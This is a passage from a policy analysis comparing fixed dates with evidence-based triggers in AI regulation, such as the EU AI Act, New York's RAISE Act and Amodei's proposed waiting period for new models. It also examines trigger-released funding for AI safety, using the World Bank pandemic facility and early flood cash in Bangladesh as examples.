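| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
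| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The bans came first because legislators had already decided these practices were unacceptable and saw no need for more evidence. The other rules came later because companies and regulators needed time to prepare. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and they need technical standards that explain how. The European standards bodies were late with these standards, so companies faced a deadline without an agreed way to comply.

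In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had declared that standards and other support were ready. The duties would begin six months after the declaration for uses such as recruitment, and 12 months after it for regulated products. If the Commission made no declaration, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

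The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the trigger but kept those two final dates. Their main reason was legal certainty. Under the Commission's version, a company might have had only six months' notice. For example, if the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the duties for recruitment software would have begun on 1 September. With a fixed date, every company knows when it must comply, and nobody can delay the rules by persuading the Commission that the standards need more work.

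The fixed dates rule out an earlier start, even if the standards are ready sooner. They also do nothing to ensure that the standards will be ready. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies do not know how to follow and passing another delay.

Legislators chose fixed dates over the Commission's trigger, even though the proposal named a decision-maker, gave companies notice and set a final date in case the trigger was never activated. This is a discouraging precedent, but it does not show that legislators would refuse a trigger based on danger, because the Commission's concerned the readiness of standards. A finding that AI had become more dangerous would be harder to define than a finding that standards were ready, and companies would have more reason to dispute it.

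### Powers to change the threshold

The AI Act lets evidence affect which models face extra duties. The developer of a model presumed to pose systemic risk because of its training compute must test it further, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt without a new law. The Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

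Under the Act, evidence determines who has extra duties, and fixed dates determine when those duties begin. This makes sense because a change to the threshold affects a few developers, whereas an uncertain starting date affects thousands of companies. But the Commission has no deadline for updating the threshold. If it delays, the threshold will become outdated, just as a number written into the law would.

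Winter and Bullock use California's vetoed SB 1047 to show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is rough because that figure leaves out the company's earlier experiments. Even so, a regulator could have responded much faster than a legislature.

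Even flexible laws have fixed parts. The AI Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so developers are often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one, with new duties for them. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to change that choice. Giving an agency more freedom would help, but agencies are less accountable to voters than legislators are, so Winter and Bullock would limit what an agency may decide and keep it under political supervision.

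### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Winter and Bullock doubt that states can handle sensitive reports as well as a national government, and the new office will be a useful test of whether they can.

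The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter because it would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition before the law took effect. New York kept the duties that produce information and left any decision to forbid a release for later.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire staff and develop methods, but the start date does not depend on what AI models can do by then. A legislature could instead make 2028 the latest start date and require audits sooner if a developer reports a serious incident or a model crosses a capability threshold.

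Audits also need consequences. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits, but does not know how to write a reporting rule that an unwilling company could not game. One solution would be for a failed audit to trigger the next step in regulation, requiring the company to get permission before releasing its next model.

### Permission to continue

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 covers all three steps. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the proposal's five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development. Under the proposal, the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative procedure.

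Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He would still rather have officials make these calls than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

An earlier draft law from Anthropic set a much higher threshold for halting a model. Anthropic had circulated the draft among lawmakers before Politico published it in October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER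 Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model even harder.

The draft's numbers would have made the trigger more precise, but the word "imminent" would have left almost no buffer.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period. A significantly more capable frontier model could not be used to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better successor without people understanding what is happening.

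Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Lotz reports that it applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier". Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company may lengthen the wait over time. It also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which supports the earlier claim by Scripps News.

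During the wait, testers can look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and engineers can improve security before the model gains a larger role in the company. Fourteen days may be too short for this. OpenAI took 26 days to go from suspecting that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical" to concluding that it was. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, though METR studied the company's progress as well as its models. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for both.

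The exemption is sensible, because a better model can help researchers find its flaws. But its boundary is hard to draw. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, and it also makes the model a better research assistant. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company decides which projects are exempt.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) had already suggested some of the details a law would need. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, a developer would have to send an auditor a hash (a short code that identifies the exact weights) and then wait a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, since some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups.

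This rule would cover a model family once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during the wait, because a ban might lead them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one checkpoint to be used early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

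A fixed wait also leaves open what happens if testers find a serious problem on the last day. The agency could extend the wait under Amodei's proposed law, but only the company could do so under Anthropic's own version. The rule would be stronger if it set a minimum number of days and required the model to pass stated tests. The minimum would discourage rushed testing, and the tests would prevent a dangerous model from being put to use simply because time had passed.

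### How much time the wait buys

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days for each model, because researchers continue with the previous one. If the old model lets them work at speed v₀ and the new one at speed v₁, a wait of w days costs:

delay = w × (1 − v₀/v₁)

If each new model makes research 25 percent faster than the last, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 12 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by about three. Over ten models, the delays from the 60-day wait would add up to 120 days.

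The wait has little effect while new models appear slowly, but a larger one if progress accelerates. If developers finished a new model every 20 days, a 60-day wait would keep researchers three models behind, and they would work at about half the speed they otherwise could. This supports Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod", the device that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

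Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the delay with the group's forecasting model. He assumed the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which is generous.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

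By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

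Even the larger estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down. Lifland considers the wait a good first step, but thinks society needs many years to make superintelligence safe. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and pause that research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project has also considered a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research.

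Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic has promised to check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which projects used the new model. It also points out that mandatory tests and waiting periods burden a rich company less than a smaller rival trying to catch up. A legally required wait with an outside auditor would answer the first complaint but not the second. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the rule only to models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

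Others fear that waiting would let China catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow them too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimated delays of two to five months are consistent with this, but leave little room for error.

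### Legislative delay and the pace of AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. The table shows how much the length of tasks that models can complete would grow during various legal delays, at two possible rates.

| Delay | Length | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
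|---|---|---|---|
| Time to block a change to the EU compute threshold | 3–6 months | 1.7- to 2.8-fold | 1.3- to 1.8-fold |
| The Omnibus delay for uses such as recruitment | 16 months | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | 19 months | 27-fold | 7-fold |
| AI Act, from becoming law to the first high-risk duties | 40 months | About 1,000-fold | 52-fold |

These figures exaggerate the problem for some rules. Even fairly simple recruitment software can discriminate against applicants, so duties designed for it will still be useful in 2027. The delay matters more for rules about weapons or automated research, where a new ability can create a danger that did not exist when legislators voted.

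The Commission also needs time to gather evidence and draft an amendment before the objection period begins, so the first row is a minimum. Changing a number under an existing power is still much faster than passing a law, which is a reason to create such powers before anyone knows what the numbers should be.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects legislation to take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel. Anthropic's 14-day wait can at least provide practical evidence to inform a future law. If the company recorded what its testers found each day, and whether they found anything after the wait ended, legislators could better choose between 14, 60 and 90 days.

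## Funding released by triggers

Legislation can take years, but a funder that has already settled the details can send money within days. Trigger-based funding has four steps:

1. The funder sets money aside or buys insurance.
2. The funder and the likely recipients agree on a trigger and a spending plan.
3. An independent party watches the indicator and confirms when it reaches the threshold.
4. The money goes out without a new decision.

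In an ordinary emergency fund, by contrast, trustees meet after the crisis has begun and may hesitate over whether to pay.

A triggered reserve releases money after a warning event. For example, a foundation might promise $10 million to outside testers once a developer declares that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A milestone grant is also conditional, but it depends on the recipient's own progress. A research group might receive its second instalment after it has built a working test. Milestone grants protect the funder from paying for a failing project, but the payments do not rise with the danger, and recipients have a reason to propose easy milestones.

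### The worth of a reserved dollar

Suppose a dollar spent on AI safety today does 1 unit of good. A funder could instead hold the dollar for a warning event that has a 40 percent chance of happening. After a warning, the dollar would be three times as useful because researchers would know which danger to work on, but it would arrive in time in only 70 percent of cases. If no warning comes, the funder spends the dollar later on ordinary work, which does 0.6 units of good. With these illustrative numbers, the reserved dollar is worth:

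0.4 × 0.7 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20

The reserve does 20 percent more good than spending now. Holding money has option value only if the funder can still use it well later. If unused money is worth nothing, the reserve's value falls to 0.84 and spending now is better. This could happen if a government department had to return unspent money at the end of the year.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which the reserve beats spending now |
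|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning | 40% | Above 27% |
| Chance that the money arrives in time | 70% | Above 53% |
| Good done by a dollar after a warning | 3 | Above 2.3 |
| Good done by an unused dollar | 0.6 | Above 0.27 |

The comparison applies to one extra dollar, not a whole budget. Most funders have some projects that would do much more than 1 unit of good per dollar, and they should fund those immediately.

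### The World Bank's pandemic facility

Donors were slow to raise money during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so in 2016 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries. It had a cash window, from which a steering body could release donors' money at its discretion, and an insurance window that paid only if an outbreak met preset criteria. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the insurance covered up to $425 million from July 2017. The Bank obtained this coverage by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if the disaster happens, and by making similar contracts with insurers.

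The insurance covered Ebola but paid nothing when the disease broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told the journalist Karin Strohecker that the bonds required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country, so deaths in Congo alone could not trigger a payment. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, observed that Congo and its neighbours appeared to be managing their borders effectively. Containing the disease may therefore have prevented them from receiving the insurance money.

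The cash window filled part of the gap, paying $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo in 2018 and 2019. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility pays out additional US$30 million* (2019) notes that this window could transfer money within days of the steering body's approval. In this case, a committee's discretion met the need better than the automatic trigger did.

COVID-19 met the insurance criteria, but only after a delay. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. The criteria also required 250 cases, 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases.

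| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The outbreak first satisfies the growth condition |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide, the independent calculation agent, reports that the outbreak has met every condition |
| 27 April | The steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money has reached its recipients |

Part of the wait was built into the trigger, because the agent needed two weeks of data to confirm growth. The steering body still had to decide how much each country would receive, and up to five more months passed before the last transfer. A spending plan that fixed the shares and recipients in advance could have removed some of that delay.

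Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) criticises the facility for paying only after an outbreak had caused a certain number of cases and deaths. The group campaigns for changes at the Bank, but the published conditions support its complaint. The World Bank points out that the eligible countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met. This is some evidence that the money came early for them, though countries that test few people also report few cases. The facility could not pay for preparation, and an unaffected country next to an outbreak received nothing.

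Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the insurance paid out about 1.8 times that amount. If they had kept the premiums as cash, they could have released the money as soon as the outbreak began. Cash would have been better if each dollar released at that point did more than 1.8 times as much good as a dollar from the insurance. Donors would also still have had the cash if no pandemic had come. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

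### Basis risk

Insurers use the term *basis risk* for the mismatch between a trigger and the need it stands for. Because of this mismatch, a trigger can fail to release funding when it is needed, as with Ebola in Congo, or release it when it is not.

The worked example assumed that the trigger was met whenever the need arose. Let c be the share of such cases that the trigger catches. When it misses one, the money stays locked and does 0.6 units of good later. Without false alarms, the reserved dollar is worth:

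0.6 + 0.6c

A perfect trigger gives the original 1.20. A trigger that catches half the cases gives 0.90, which is less than spending now. The reserve breaks even with spending now if the trigger catches two-thirds of the cases.

Giving a committee discretion to release the money can reduce the problem. If it could do so just as quickly in half of the cases the trigger missed, c would rise from 50 to 75 percent and the dollar would be worth 1.05. But a committee also brings back the hesitation the trigger was supposed to prevent, so a funder might leave only part of the reserve to its judgement.

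Funders usually lose less from a false alarm than regulators do, because a grant made without an emergency can still do some good. The cost-loss rule therefore justifies a lower threshold for releasing money than for restricting a model.

### Cash before a flood

In July 2020 the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency, sent cash to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh as a severe flood approached its peak. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan with two triggers. The first was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 percent chance that the river would exceed a flow expected once in five years. When this trigger was met on 4 July, staff began phoning households to check their details. The second used a five-day forecast and a water level 0.85 metres above the government's danger mark. It was met on 11 July, and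 more than half of the households received their money on 14 July.

Each payment was worth $53, or about two weeks' food, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers*. The money arrived an average of seven days before the local flood peak. After the previous year's flood, comparable aid had taken 100 days to arrive.

The agency could not assign the money at random during an emergency, but its payment system accidentally created a comparison group. To save time, the agency used a single mobile-money company, and households on the same lists received nothing if their account with that company was inactive or they gave incorrect details. The researchers surveyed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 excluded households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. After five months, they asked a smaller group about hunger during the flood.

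| Outcome | Households without cash | Difference with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day | 80% | 4 percentage points higher |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 higher |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 4 percentage points higher |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 18 percentage points lower |

Households that received cash also lost slightly fewer assets, but their borrowing did not change significantly. After five months, the other households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in the households that received cash were still eating better.

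These results show, with some reservations, that early cash helped. People with working accounts had slightly more schooling and may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The hunger figures also depend on what people remembered. More importantly, the study compared early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that money before a flood does more good than the same money immediately afterwards. Each extra day of warning appeared to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

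The plan had some basis risk because it relied on one river gauge, while local peaks ranged from mid-July to early August. Accurate forecasts kept the risk small, and poor households would have benefited from the cash even without a flood. But a funder with an excellent trigger can still fail to reach many of the people it wants to help. The payment system excluded many more people, and the agency paid fewer than 60 percent of the 40,000 households it had aimed to help.

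Pople and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the forecasts to decades of investment in hydrology and to favourable geography. AI funders have no comparable record for forecasting a dangerous model, so it is harder for them to know how much money to hold back.

### Models of when to spend on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They imagined one funder controlling all the philanthropic money for AI safety. Each year it can pay for safety research, buy influence over how companies develop AI, or save. Its money M grows at a rate of return r and falls with spending x:

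dM/dt = rM − x

The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI arrives safely:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of a good outcome given the research and influence accumulated by then. The discount rate d allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Saving earns interest, but the money does no good if AGI arrives before it is spent. Spending everything at once is inefficient because returns diminish, and in the main version, doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research.

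Recommended spending under the model was between 5 and 35 percent of capital a year, compared with actual spending of at most 3 percent at the time. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely to arrive around 2030 and was hard to make safe. With a median arrival date of 2040 and medium difficulty, the rate was about 12 percent.

One version of the model included a "fire alarm" that gave the funder the exact date of AGI's arrival. If the funder could spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months, the value of U rose by 36 percent. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money, it rose by 56 percent. The alarm in the model never fails, so there is no basis risk, which weakens these results as support for a triggered reserve. The alarm also raised the recommended spending before the warning, so a funder that expects a warning should not assume that it can wait until then to begin.

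The numbers are weak evidence for any particular spending rate. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admitted that he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It also largely leaves out safety research that other people fund. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5 percent a year, even if AGI was expected soon.

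*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* presents a later and simpler model, which spreads donations evenly over the time that remains. A donor who thinks AI is equally likely to make money irrelevant in five years or in ten would give 15 percent of the original sum each year for five years and 5 percent a year after that. If the donor's median estimate is seven years, the first year's share is about 20 percent. The donor recalculates every year, so new evidence changes the rate of spending without a preset trigger.

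### The dispute over saving

In 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. He suggested in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. Donors could then pay for AI systems to research safety and defences against disease, without having to find and hire people. He thinks money could still be useful after AGI arrives. If he is right, both the good done after a warning and the value of unused money would be higher in the worked example.

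Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends that a large donor give 30 to 50 percent of their budget before the end of 2029, rather than the roughly 5 percent it says MacAskill's unpublished draft suggested. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, stands to benefit if donors give sooner, but two of its reasons are persuasive.

High investment returns are much less valuable to a donor if other donors earn them too, and many future donors already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor has $1 billion and could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, and $100 billion a year from other donors also grows tenfold, the donor's $10 billion will be only 1 percent of the total.

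Manifund's other strong point is that new organisations need years to find useful work, train staff and earn trust. MacAskill partly shares this concern, conceding that his argument could fail if large-scale giving requires a sequence of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can speed up. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time to build. A reserve released after a warning could not create such a community quickly.

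Saving also depends on the donor keeping both the money and the original purpose. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer attributed $32.3 billion to donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that a donor can guard against a change of purpose by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. The foundation could hold the money until a stated trigger occurs, but a badly chosen trigger would then be harder to correct.

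### What AI funders have done

Large AI funders have recently explained why they are spending more now, rather than what would make them release a reserve. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that a lot of urgent work needs money and that a larger field would be ready to use the new donations the funder expects. The funder considers money today worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

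In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI capabilities were making technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting some of this work in the meantime. An explicit trigger that increased the budget when models reached stated capabilities could have shortened the delay, if good projects had been ready for the money.

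Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes a grant to improve how the American government detects and responds to advanced AI threats. Such work could provide the warning needed to release a reserve, but the grant was not conditional on a warning. Funders do not have to publish their reserves or the terms of their grants, so triggers and milestone payments may be more common than they appear from these public statements.

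Funders also have to consider where they keep a reserve. The Next Web warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny became stronger. If the warning event in the worked example halved the value of the reserve, a reserved dollar would be worth 0.78 instead of 1.20. Bad news about safety does not always lower share prices, since Anthropic's rose on the day it announced its delay. A funder could still hold the reserve in government bonds, accepting lower growth so that the money is available when needed.

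Some spending now can make a reserve more useful later. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about GPT-6 Astra within 26 days, so a grant round lasting several months would have been too slow to pay for outside testing. A funder could choose testers beforehand, sign contracts and pay them to keep staff available. Suppose this uses 10 cents of each reserved dollar and raises the chance that the rest arrives in time from 70 to 90 percent:

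0.9 × (0.4 × 0.9 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 1.30

The preparation is worthwhile even if it has no other benefit. A funder could easily confirm a developer's public declaration that a model had crossed a threshold, but a trigger based on such declarations would have released no money after the attack on Hugging Face. The funder would need a second trigger for serious incidents, or a share of the money that it could release at its discretion when no trigger applies.
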